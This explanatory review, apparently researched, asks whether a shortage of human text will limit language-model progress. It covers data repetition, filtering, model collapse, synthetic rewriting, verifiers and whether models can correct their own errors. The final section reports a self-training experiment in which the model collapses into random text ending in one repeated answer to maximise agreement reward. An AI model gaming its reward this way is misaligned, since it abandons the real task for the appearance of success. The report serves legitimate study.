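Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. For a fixed number of operations, the formula gives the lowest error when the size term is b/a, or about 0.82, times the data term. For a model whose optimal amount of training text is 300 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.036 and the size term is 0.030, so the error is 0.066 above E. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would still be 0.036 above E.

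If text were unlimited, developers could achieve the same reduction by increasing both parameters and tokens. The error above E would then fall in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)), where C is the computing power. With the original constants, the exponent is about −0.154, so reducing the error from 0.066 to 0.036 takes about 50 times as much computing power, or 1.7 orders of magnitude. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, it takes about 56 times as much.

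With a fixed amount of text, 50 times the computing power would not necessarily bring a model to the floor. Each increase in size would remove less error than the last, so developers would need far more computing power for the same gain than if they also had new text. Epoch AI calculates that the whole effective stock of text would support a training run of about 5 × 10^28 operations at the standard ratio of tokens to parameters, and Mohri and colleagues put the largest current pretraining runs at about 5 × 10^26. On those figures, computing power could grow a hundredfold before the text ran out, though overtraining would use up the text sooner.

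### Repeating the same text

The calculation treats every token in the effective stock as new, although the stock includes repeats. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens to test the effect of repeating data. For a fixed amount of computing power, training for up to four epochs (full passes through the dataset) gave almost the same prediction error as training on the same number of new tokens.

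Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the loss of value more directly. They compared each model that repeated its text with models of the same size that saw only new text. Let U be the number of distinct tokens, D the total number a model trains on including repeats, and U_eq the number of distinct tokens that would have produced the same error in a single epoch. The value of a repeated token is then

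(U_eq − U) / (D − U)

Suppose a model that reads a billion tokens four times does as well as one that reads 3.4 billion new tokens once. The 3 billion repeated tokens were then worth 2.4 billion new ones, or 0.8 of a new token each.

In the experiments, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 new tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a new token after about four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. Overtrained models can therefore be trained on the same text more times, which partly offsets their greater need for text.

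Chai and Xiong also found a stricter limit than the floor in the original formula. When they fixed the amount of distinct text, their fitted curves showed the error falling to a minimum and then rising. With 500 million distinct tokens, the best model had 164 million parameters and trained for 5.3 epochs. Spending more computing power made predictions worse, whether it went on a larger model or on more epochs. In their fit, the extra error from repetition grows almost in proportion to

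z = (R − 1) × N/U

where R is the number of epochs. Both a larger model and more repetition increase z. If this holds for much larger models, Epoch AI's two further orders of magnitude are too optimistic for any training run that relies on repeated text.

It is unclear whether it holds. The models behind these curves had at most 361 million parameters, and Chai and Xiong used only one training method. They note that other methods, such as regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely, can change the lowest error possible with a fixed dataset. The minimum therefore depends partly on the training method.

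Developers also rarely repeat all their training text the same number of times. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), models could tolerate 15 to 20 repetitions of scarce text that was part of a larger mixture. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that developers can usually repeat a kind of text more often if it is easy to predict. But *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that repetition did more harm to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Small trials can also mislead developers about how much repetition a full training run will tolerate. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) notes that a small trial may use a scarce dataset only once, while a full run with the same mixture of sources repeats it many times.

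### Using text that filters discard

Developers have to repeat text partly because they discard so much of it. Mohri and colleagues tested whether discarding it is necessary. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half of the sample and the strictest kept 2.1%. They then trained models of several sizes on each version until performance stopped improving or they ran out of computing power.

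The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, made better predictions after training on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any filtered version. Mohri and colleagues measured prediction error on cleaner text, including educational web pages, so the advantage of unfiltered training did not come from better predictions of low-quality text.

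Mohri and colleagues also added junk text on purpose. Documents made of random invented words did little harm to large models. Real documents with their words in random order helped the larger models in most cases, even though there was up to eight times as much scrambled text as text in the original sample. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", so a model can learn something from it. They suggest that a large model has enough capacity to keep what it learns from bad text separate from what it learns from good text, while a small one does not.

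Discarded text is therefore a reserve, but developers cannot benefit from it yet. Mohri and colleagues predict that, for the 240 trillion tokens Common Crawl had collected before 2023, training on unfiltered text would beat training on text from a standard filter only at about 10^30 operations. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest current pretraining runs, and ten times the level projected for 2030 in a forecast they cite. The prediction is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample held 10 billion tokens.

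Less extreme results support the same conclusion. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, training on a larger dataset of slightly lower quality consistently worked better than repeating a small, excellent one. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* concludes that moderate filtering with some repetition is probably better than either extreme.

*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports the opposite for German. Models with up to a billion parameters scored higher on benchmarks when trained repeatedly on a strictly filtered dataset than when trained on a random selection of new text, even when the repetition went well beyond four epochs. The models were small, which favours filtering. The result may also depend on using benchmarks as the measure. Mohri and colleagues cite research in which a quality filter improved benchmark scores without making models better at predicting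 high-quality text.

A filter may still be necessary to remove falsehoods. Mohri and colleagues expect a model of any size to learn the wrong capital if enough documents state that the capital of France is Copenhagen. They had GPT-5 mini examine web documents related to exam questions in four subjects, and it found at least ten times as many that supported the right answer as contradicted it. But exam questions mostly cover settled facts, so this result is weak evidence about popular misconceptions, where most of the available text may be wrong.

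### Private text and other media

Public web pages are only part of what people have written. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens, or 1,000 trillion. Using all of it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, because datasets have been growing so fast. They doubt developers will use much of it, because training on private messages would seriously violate people's privacy and competing companies control different parts of the supply. Developers do buy some text. Stanford HAI reports that the New York Times agreed in May 2025 to license its articles to Amazon for training.

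Paying people to write more would not help much either. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year. That is about as much text as Common Crawl already holds, and the wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

Villalobos and colleagues conclude that neither images nor video would be enough to prevent a shortage. Counting an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens, they estimate that the stock of images is equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and the stock of video to 1,350 trillion. Scientific instruments produce far more data, for example in genetics, but it is unclear how much of it would help a language model. The remaining possibility is text written by models, which is plentiful but has its own problems.

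Most people who study these limits are not convinced that they will stop progress. Villalobos and colleagues expect other sources of data and more efficient methods to overcome the shortage. They cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2023 estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt scaling. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a lack of data would slow very rapid AI progress but not prevent it from accelerating.

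### Learning more from each token

Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Some of that saving comes from using data better, though nobody knows how much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data, as *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already proposed.

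An experiment published in September 2026 tried to separate the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one published method for building a model and one public training dataset. The methods ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a carefully filtered selection from the wider web. The experimenters trained models using combinations of these methods and datasets, then scored them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

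Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 method to the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so better data helped about as much with an old method as with a new one.

These figures do not show that data matters three times as much as model design in the largest systems. The biggest training runs in the experiment used 10^19 operations, about 50 million times fewer than the largest current pretraining runs. The experimenters suggest that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room for mediocre text. They also argue that better model design has helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment cannot measure. The results also depend on the methods and datasets they chose, and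 on training settings they could only partly optimise.

The experiment also does not test what happens when text runs out. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 operations needs only about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText holds about 9 billion. The amount of text was never the constraint, so the gain from data came from better text. Much of the improvement came from selecting the best parts of the same web archive, and gains from such selection cannot continue indefinitely. The experimenters accept that pretraining progress could stall if synthetic (model-written) text proves a poor substitute. They add that this would not determine the future of AI as a whole, since many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning.

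## Can models learn from text they wrote themselves?

Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that AI laboratories obviously use synthetic data widely. But their experiment compared better data with better model design, and did not test whether synthetic text can extend a body of human text without making models worse. Other researchers have tested this, and their results seem to conflict. Models that learn only from the output of earlier models get steadily worse, while models that learn from a mixture of human text and rewritten text often improve faster than on human text alone.

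### How model collapse happens

Model collapse occurs when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models and lose first rare cases, then accuracy. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trace it mainly to sampling. For example, a model may have learned exactly that one in every 1,000 documents mentions a certain rare disease. If it writes 1,000 documents to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. The successor will then never mention it, and no later model can recover it from the text it receives.

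The same thing can happen to any rare case in any generation, so variety shrinks. Shumailov and colleagues show that if every generation learns its sample perfectly and the sample size stays fixed, the process always ends with a model that produces only one output. Real models also make errors because a network may be unable to represent the data exactly and training may not find the best settings. These errors can add false material while the rare cases disappear.

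A bell curve shows how fast variety can shrink. Draw 100 numbers from the curve, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 numbers from that one, and so on. The variance of a curve measures its spread, as the average squared distance of its values from their mean. The most direct way to fit a new curve is to use the average squared distance of the 100 numbers from their own mean. This is slightly too small on average, because the numbers are closer to their own mean than to the true one. With n numbers, the expected variance is (n − 1)/n times the previous variance, so for n = 100

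expected variance after k generations = 0.99^k × original variance

The expected variance halves in about 69 generations. With 1,000 numbers per generation, it would take about 693.

Statisticians usually correct the fit by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. Even with this correction, Shumailov and colleagues prove that the actual variance falls to zero with probability 1, and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) also proves that repeated fitting makes a bell curve collapse. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 50% fall followed by a 50% rise leaves only 75% of the original. The average across runs stays constant because a few runs end with an enormous variance while almost all the others shrink. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore warns that an average over many runs can hide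 a collapse that is very likely in any one of them.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested Meta's OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a 64-token continuation of every passage in the dataset, and fine-tuned the next model on those continuations. Later generations became worse at predicting the real articles. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

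The method probably exaggerated the loss of variety, because the researchers generated text with beam search. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random, so it leaves out unusual wording even without sampling error.

### Adding to human text instead of replacing it

Most early studies of collapse assumed that each generation's output replaces the previous training data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with accumulation, in which new output is added to all the earlier data. They trained a series of small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters), each from scratch, on simple children's stories. Prediction error rose from one generation to the next when the data were replaced, and stayed the same or fell when the data accumulated. Replacement caused more damage when the models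 generated text at a low temperature.

The accumulated datasets were also larger, which could have explained the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this by replacing the old data with a growing amount of synthetic text. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories and having more text both helped. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the starting data but does not directly test the value of human writing.

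The difference can be calculated exactly for linear regression, a much simpler method that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let c be the average squared error of the model trained on the original data, beyond the noise that no model can predict. After n generations, counting that model as the first, the error is

replacement: c × n

accumulation: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten generations, the error is 10c with replacement and about 1.55c with accumulation. The error with accumulation never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c. By generation n, the newest batch makes up 1/n of the data, so its random error shifts the fit only 1/n as much as it would with replacement. Squaring that shift gives the 1/n² in the formula.

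This derivation assumes that the errors in different generations are independent and average to zero. If every synthetic batch also shifted the fit by the same small amount b, the shifts would add up to b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). That sum grows without limit, although it reaches only about 1.9b after ten generations. Accumulating data therefore protects less well against an error that every generation repeats.

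Accumulating data also did not fully prevent deterioration in the image models that Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested. The error of models trained on accumulated pictures of faces still rose slowly, and the models stopped producing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites another result in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed.

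These findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for error that keeps growing with each generation of models. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) uses it whenever a model trained on synthetic data does worse than the model that generated the data. An error that stops growing at 1.64c can count as collapse only under the second definition.

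Laboratories come closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. Meta's training datasets grew more than tenfold between Llama 1 and Llama 3, and a laboratory has no reason to delete web pages it collected before chatbots became common. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that keeping a high enough share of real data is critical for stable training. The remaining danger is in newly collected text, because Shumailov and colleagues note that nobody knows how to track model-written pages across the whole web, which gives an advantage to developers who collected their data early.

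### Rewriting human text for pretraining

Laboratories also differ from the collapse experiments in that much of their synthetic pretraining text consists of rewritten human documents, so a person still chose the subject and supplied most of the facts. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic data as a standard component of training and cites one dataset, Nemotron-CC, whose developers rephrased two trillion tokens.

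Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), led by a team at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to measure the effect of training on model-written text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports that, with a large training budget, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text. "Textbooks" generated from keywords or outlines instead of complete documents did notably worse alone. A mixture with one-third textbooks eventually beat web text, but one with two-thirds did not.

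Part of the speed-up may have come from cleaning up bad writing, since the comparison was with unfiltered web pages. The researchers also tested only one round of training on synthetic text, so the results give little evidence about whether models collapse over repeated rounds.

Niklaus and colleagues compared synthetic text with a stronger baseline, the filtered web dataset DCLM. They rewrote web pages as tables, mathematics problems, tutorials and lists of questions and answers, then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on mixtures of this synthetic text and ordinary web text. For all four formats, models trained on the mixture scored higher on benchmarks than models trained on the synthetic text alone. With tutorials, the average score was 14.3 for an equal mixture, 12.3 for synthetic text alone and 13.8 for DCLM.

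Kang and colleagues got the best results with around 30% synthetic text. In a test by Niklaus and colleagues, 60% to 80% worked best, and any proportion from 10% to 90% beat the baseline. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted varied human text, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks made up largely of questions. Text rewritten as questions and answers should help more with such benchmarks. On two tests of everyday common sense, models trained on Niklaus and colleagues' synthetic formats did worse than models trained on ordinary web text.

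Niklaus and colleagues compared 1,000 mathematics problems written by each of two small models, and found that variety mattered more than consistent formatting. Qwen 3 followed the requested format every time, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time, yet SmolLM2's output was better training material. It was also more varied. 115 of Qwen 3's problems began with identical text, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared only three times. For most kinds of rewriting, a generator with one billion parameters did about as well as one with 27 billion. The larger one should have helped more if the gains came mainly from facts the generator had already learned.

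Rewriting can also get more out of a fixed supply of human text. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, gave models only 5% to 15% of the text that scaling laws recommend for their size. They trained some models on this text repeatedly and others on the text plus rewritten versions of it. In the main tests, the number of new human tokens needed to match rewriting was 3.4 to 5.2 times the number needed to match repetition. With rewriting, a model with 2 billion parameters and 4 billion tokens of human text did as well on benchmarks as if it had been trained once on 74 billion new tokens, compared with 22 billion for repetition.

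The method depended on faithful rewriting. Yu and Xiong rewarded the generator for staying close to the source, for writing well and for producing text that the model being trained had not yet learned. In one test, the benefit fell from 5.2 times that of repetition to 2.1 times when they removed the reward for faithfulness. It fell to 2.8 times when they instead discarded earlier synthetic text in each round, which fits the evidence for keeping earlier text.

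Part of the gain came from other data, because the models that generated and judged the text had learned from more than the original documents. New human text was still better for some purposes. On a test of choosing how an everyday scene continues, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% with rewriting and 56.5% when it trained on new human text instead. If rewriting helped the largest models as much as it helped these small ones, and datasets kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, rewriting would delay a shortage of text by between one and two years.

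### Can a model's output contain new information?

A theorem called the data-processing inequality seems to rule out learning anything from synthetic text that the original text did not already contain. Let W be some fact about the world, X the text a model learned from, and Y the text the model writes. Then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds whenever Y depends on W only through X. If the training text contains no information about the melting point of a new compound, the model's output can't reveal it, however much the model writes. A second model might learn the melting point from the first model's output if the first had read other documents with information about it, but the information would have come from those documents.

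The language-technology researcher Anna Rogers draws a similar conclusion about language models in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026). She argues that synthetic data can improve a model's grasp of form but not of content. Developers can generate more example summaries to teach a model how to summarise, but the facts in those summaries have to keep coming from people.

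The inequality is correct, but its definition of information counts anything that follows from the data as already known. By that definition, a student who knows the axioms of geometry gains no information from reading a proof of Pythagoras's theorem, because the theorem follows from the axioms. The student still learns something, because working out the proof alone might have taken years. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues make the same point in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) about AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training procedure fit into a short description, so by the classical measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

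Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. For data X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that can predict the data within that time, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, P(X) is the probability the program gives to the data, and E is the average over possible data. The second term is the number of bits needed to record whatever the program fails to predict. The epiplexity is the length of the best program. Random digits have low epiplexity because no pattern makes a longer program worthwhile, and a repeating sequence does too, because a very short program predicts it. Data with many different patterns that a learner can discover has high epiplexity.

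To test whether computation alone can create such structure, Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1. They compared three rules, each a tiny program that updates every cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. They then trained language models to predict each row after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, the result looked random and the models made no progress. Only rule 54 produced much for the models to learn. They kept improving as they trained with more computing power, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

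The form of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with either the moves or the final position written first. Both versions contain the same information in the classical sense. The position-first version was harder to predict, but models with enough computing power learned more structure from it. This may help explain why turning a web page into a table or a set of questions can improve training even when the facts stay the same.

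Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity measures how much structure a model can learn, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task. A model could work out a theorem that nobody has written down, because the theorem follows from known axioms, but it would still need observation to learn the result of an experiment that existing knowledge leaves open. The data-processing argument is therefore weak as a limit on mathematics, but strong as a limit on knowledge that can only come from experience.

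### What an outside filter adds

Working out consequences helps only if the results are right. *Beyond Model Collapse* tested this with a transformer that learned arithmetic. Researchers used one model to generate 10 million examples, 50 times as many as it had learned from. A second model trained on all this output, unchecked, did worse than the first. When a perfect verifier selected the correct examples, accuracy nearly doubled. The second model could also outperform the first with an imperfect verifier, starting at about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 means random selection and 1 means perfect selection.

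Selection helps because the verifier supplies information that the generator lacked. Suppose a model writes eight answers that it considers equally likely, and exactly one is correct. Identifying it provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, even though the model wrote every word. A proof checker contributes computation, since the correct answer already followed from the axioms. A laboratory experiment also contributes an observation of the world, so the data-processing inequality no longer limits the model to what its original text contained. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same kind of selection.

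A verifier's errors also limit what a model can learn from its own text. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear model that repeatedly generates data, discards whatever a verifier rejects and trains on the rest. Filtering improves the model at first by removing random errors, but over many rounds the model converges on the verifier's best estimate, including any mistake in it. A stricter filter changes how quickly this happens but not where the model ends up. If the verifier is a person with a false belief, or another model that learned the same falsehood, filtering will reinforce the error.

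Yi and colleagues trained an image model on only 500 real handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own output 40 times. The images degraded badly without a filter, but with one they became about as clear as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real examples. The filter worked only because it already contained knowledge of what the digits should look like.

Filtering for correctness does not guarantee variety. Yi and colleagues cite a theoretical result that repeatedly selecting the outputs people prefer raises the average rating to its maximum but destroys diversity. A filter can only select from the outputs a model produces, so it cannot restore a rare fact that no longer appears in them.

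## Can a model correct its own errors, biases and contradictions?

A model trained on human text contains many false beliefs, and if it is used to filter training text, it will reinforce them. The neuroscientist Brette, in *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, argues that developers cannot avoid this by choosing better text. Expecting more text to give a model more knowledge assumes that the texts are consistent, but some state that the Earth is round and others that it is flat. Academic textbooks also contradict one another, because new theories replace old ones and every field has rival theories. Brette describes science as a debate in which people try to resolve contradictions. In his view, a statistical model of the debate does not resolve them, and it gives one answer or the opposite with the same apparent confidence, depending on how the question is worded.

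Human knowledge is inconsistent, as Brette says, but scientists start from the same contradictory literature. They make progress by noticing a contradiction, working out which side is wrong and rejecting it. His argument therefore depends on whether a model can do the same. Pretraining might do some of this automatically, if correct answers are easier to learn than wrong ones.

### Does pretraining favour the truth?

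Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text, the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced the errors in every problem of the same type. Krestnikov then measured

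share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong 1) + P(wrong 2) + …)

P is the probability the model assigns to a solution, and the sum includes every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

When the errors were random, the largest of these models (86 million parameters) scored 59.0%, so it favoured correct solutions more than their frequency could explain. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of all four sizes scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, so training did not weaken these errors as it had the random ones. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

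A more common test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, would have made the effect look much larger. On that test, the same model gave the correct solution a higher probability 87.4% of the time. But suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each of ten wrong solutions 5%. The correct solution wins every comparison, even though the wrong ones are just as likely in total.

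Coherent falsehoods do not always survive. One false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, lost out to the correct solutions, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for why. Krestnikov had suspected that random errors lose because a model has to memorise each one separately, but two experiments designed to confirm this did not do so. In a further test, with models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the share of correct solutions was about 55% when the choice of wrong answer followed no pattern the models could learn, and about 43% when it followed a learnable pattern.

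These models were small and learned only mathematics, but the results support a narrower version of Brette's claim, in which pretraining removes scattered mistakes while leaving organised systems of false belief, such as astrology, largely intact. Majority voting has the same weakness when writers share an error, but in these models it appears even when true and false answers are equally common.

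Ordinary text also contains clues about which sources to trust. *Formality is Favored* (2024) reports that models trained on conflicting claims prefer the kinds of source that people prefer, such as newspapers and scientific reports. It proposes that models learn to favour the types of source that tend to agree with the rest of the training text. This would help a model reject a careless rumour, but not a falsehood that respectable sources repeat.

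### Biases and contradictions in current models

Some shared errors come from how people think, regardless of the theories they hold. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews evidence that language models reproduce several well-known human biases. Models show anchoring, in which early information influences a judgement too much, and framing effects, in which logically equivalent questions get different answers. They also tend to favour information that fits what came earlier in the conversation. Slightly rewording a moral question can lead them to contradictory judgements.

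Human text is only one cause of biases in models. In a transformer, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the order of information can affect the answer whatever the training text contains. Training on human ratings can add the raters' biases. Models also have some weaknesses to a much greater degree than people do, such as earlier information interfering with their recall of later updates. Cleaner text would therefore remove only part of the problem. Song and colleagues also note that a bias reduced in one context often returns in another. Most of the studies they cite date from 2023 to 2025, so their survey is better evidence of the range of biases than of how strong each one is in the newest models.

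Combining many people's views can also create contradictions that none of them holds. Suppose three writers discuss a lake:

| | The lake is polluted | If the lake is polluted, the fish will die | The fish will die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Writer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each writer is consistent. If a model gave the most common answer to each question, its answers would be that the lake is polluted, that pollution will kill the fish, and that the fish will live.

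Other contradictions arise because a model fails to draw simple conclusions from what it has learned. Language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", which researchers call the reversal curse. For example, a model that has read many times that the composer of a certain opera is Ada Brandt may name her when asked who composed the opera, but fail to name the opera when asked what Ada Brandt composed. Pretraining on text in this order makes her name more probable after the title, but does not make the title more probable after her name.

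Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a related failure when facts change. They trained models from four families, with about 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, on invented facts such as the cure for an imaginary disease. They then trained the same models on sentences that gave a different cure. The models gave the new answer when asked to name the cure, but accepted both the old and the new one when asked whether a particular treatment was the cure. The new sentences never stated that the old answer was wrong, and the models did not infer it.

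A milder form of this problem persists in commercial models from 2026. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a song had held a certain position on the Billboard Hot 100 in a certain week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. This difference shrank as the time between the song's actual week and the week in the question grew to five weeks. The experiments did not include reversed questions, so they do not show whether these models still have the reversal curse.

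### The generation-verification gap

To correct an error without help, a model has to judge answers better than it produces them. The generation-verification gap measures this difference. *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines it by comparing a model's average score before and after a verifier has weighted its answers. In the simplest case, where the verifier accepts some answers and rejects the rest,

gap = average score of accepted answers − average score of all answers

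When the same model generates and judges the answers, the gap shows how much it could gain from training on its own selection.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly. When it checks its answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right, 24 percentage points more than before checking. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, only 40% of the accepted answers would be right, and the model would learn nothing from training on them about which answers were right.

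The gap is negative when a model accepts a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. If 40% of a model's answers were right, and it accepted 30% of those and 80% of the wrong ones, only 20% of the accepted answers would be right, and training on them would make the model worse. This can easily happen with a popular misconception, because the text that led the model to give the wrong answer also leads it to accept that answer.

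Even a useful gap can close quickly. In the first example, suppose the model always makes the same judgement about the same answer. After one round of training, its answers resemble the 32 right and 18 wrong ones it accepted. When it checks them again, it accepts all 50, so it learns nothing more. To keep improving, the model would also need better judgement. *Mind the Gap* adds that the model must produce varied answers, since a model that gives only one answer to each question has nothing to select from.

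Davidson and colleagues distinguish different kinds of gap between producing an answer and checking it. Many mathematical problems are harder to solve than to check. With facts, the gap is like the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. In their experiments, models learned to recognise an invented fact before they could recall it, and later training on unrelated facts damaged recall much more than recognition.

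They also found a gap between recalling and checking facts in commercial models. When they asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of NBA games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When they proposed scores instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, it would accept 40 right answers and 6 wrong ones out of every 100, so 87% of the accepted answers would be right. But this probably exaggerates how much it could improve, because the researchers supplied the incorrect scores, and a model is likely to find its own wrong answers more plausible.

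The factual gap appears only when a model has seen a fact often enough to recognise it but not often enough to recall it. On subjects with very little coverage, such as old lottery results, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 could neither recognise nor recall the facts. On well-covered subjects, they could do both, which left little to gain. A model can therefore use the gap to recover facts it has half learned, but not to find facts that are missing from its training text.

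Asking a second model may not reveal the first model's errors. On questions about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were each more than 90% accurate, but they got the same questions wrong more than twice as often as they would have by chance. Agreement between two models trained on similar text is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between independent sources.

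### Checking an answer without outside help

Early language models were poor at checking their own reasoning. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models did not correct their reasoning errors without outside help. Google Research's *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* (2024) reported one likely reason, which is that models had trouble finding mistakes. A model that cannot find a mistake is as likely to make a correct answer wrong as to fix an incorrect one. Researchers gave models from the GPT series step-by-step reasoning that contained simple, unambiguous mistakes, and the best model located them with 52.9% accuracy.

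These results are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can strengthen habits such as rechecking a step or abandoning a failed approach, and the model can later use these habits without a verifier. This does not show that the model could have learned them alone, because which habits training strengthened depended on an outside check.

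Longer reasoning helps most when a model can work out the answer again, as in a calculation. It helps much less with facts that can't be deduced, such as the score of an old basketball game. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how often GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 recalled facts correctly, or to how well they judged whether statements were true overall. It did affect the kind of mistakes they made, with the OpenAI models accepting more of both the true and the false statements.

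### Training on the model's own agreement

Developers could try to turn a model's judgement into a training signal. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The training procedure treated the most common final answer as correct, rewarded every solution that reached it, then updated the model and moved on to new problems. The procedure never used the true answers.

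The method works when the most common answer is right more often than a typical single answer. As with a vote among human writers, scattered mistakes do little harm, but a mistake that many solutions share can win the vote, and training then reinforces it.

At its peak, this training roughly doubled the model's average score on three mathematics competitions it had not trained on. With two of the three sets of training problems, the model did about as well as one trained on the true answers. With the third, harder set, it reached 75% of the final performance of a model trained on true answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

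After the collapse, the model wrote random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, because this earned the highest reward. If 20 out of 32 solutions agree, the average reward is 20/32, or about 0.63. If a model answers "7" to every problem, all the solutions agree and the average reward is 1. Shafayat and colleagues saw the model's reward jump as its accuracy fell. Developers can stop the training before the collapse by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers, but those answers come from outside the model.

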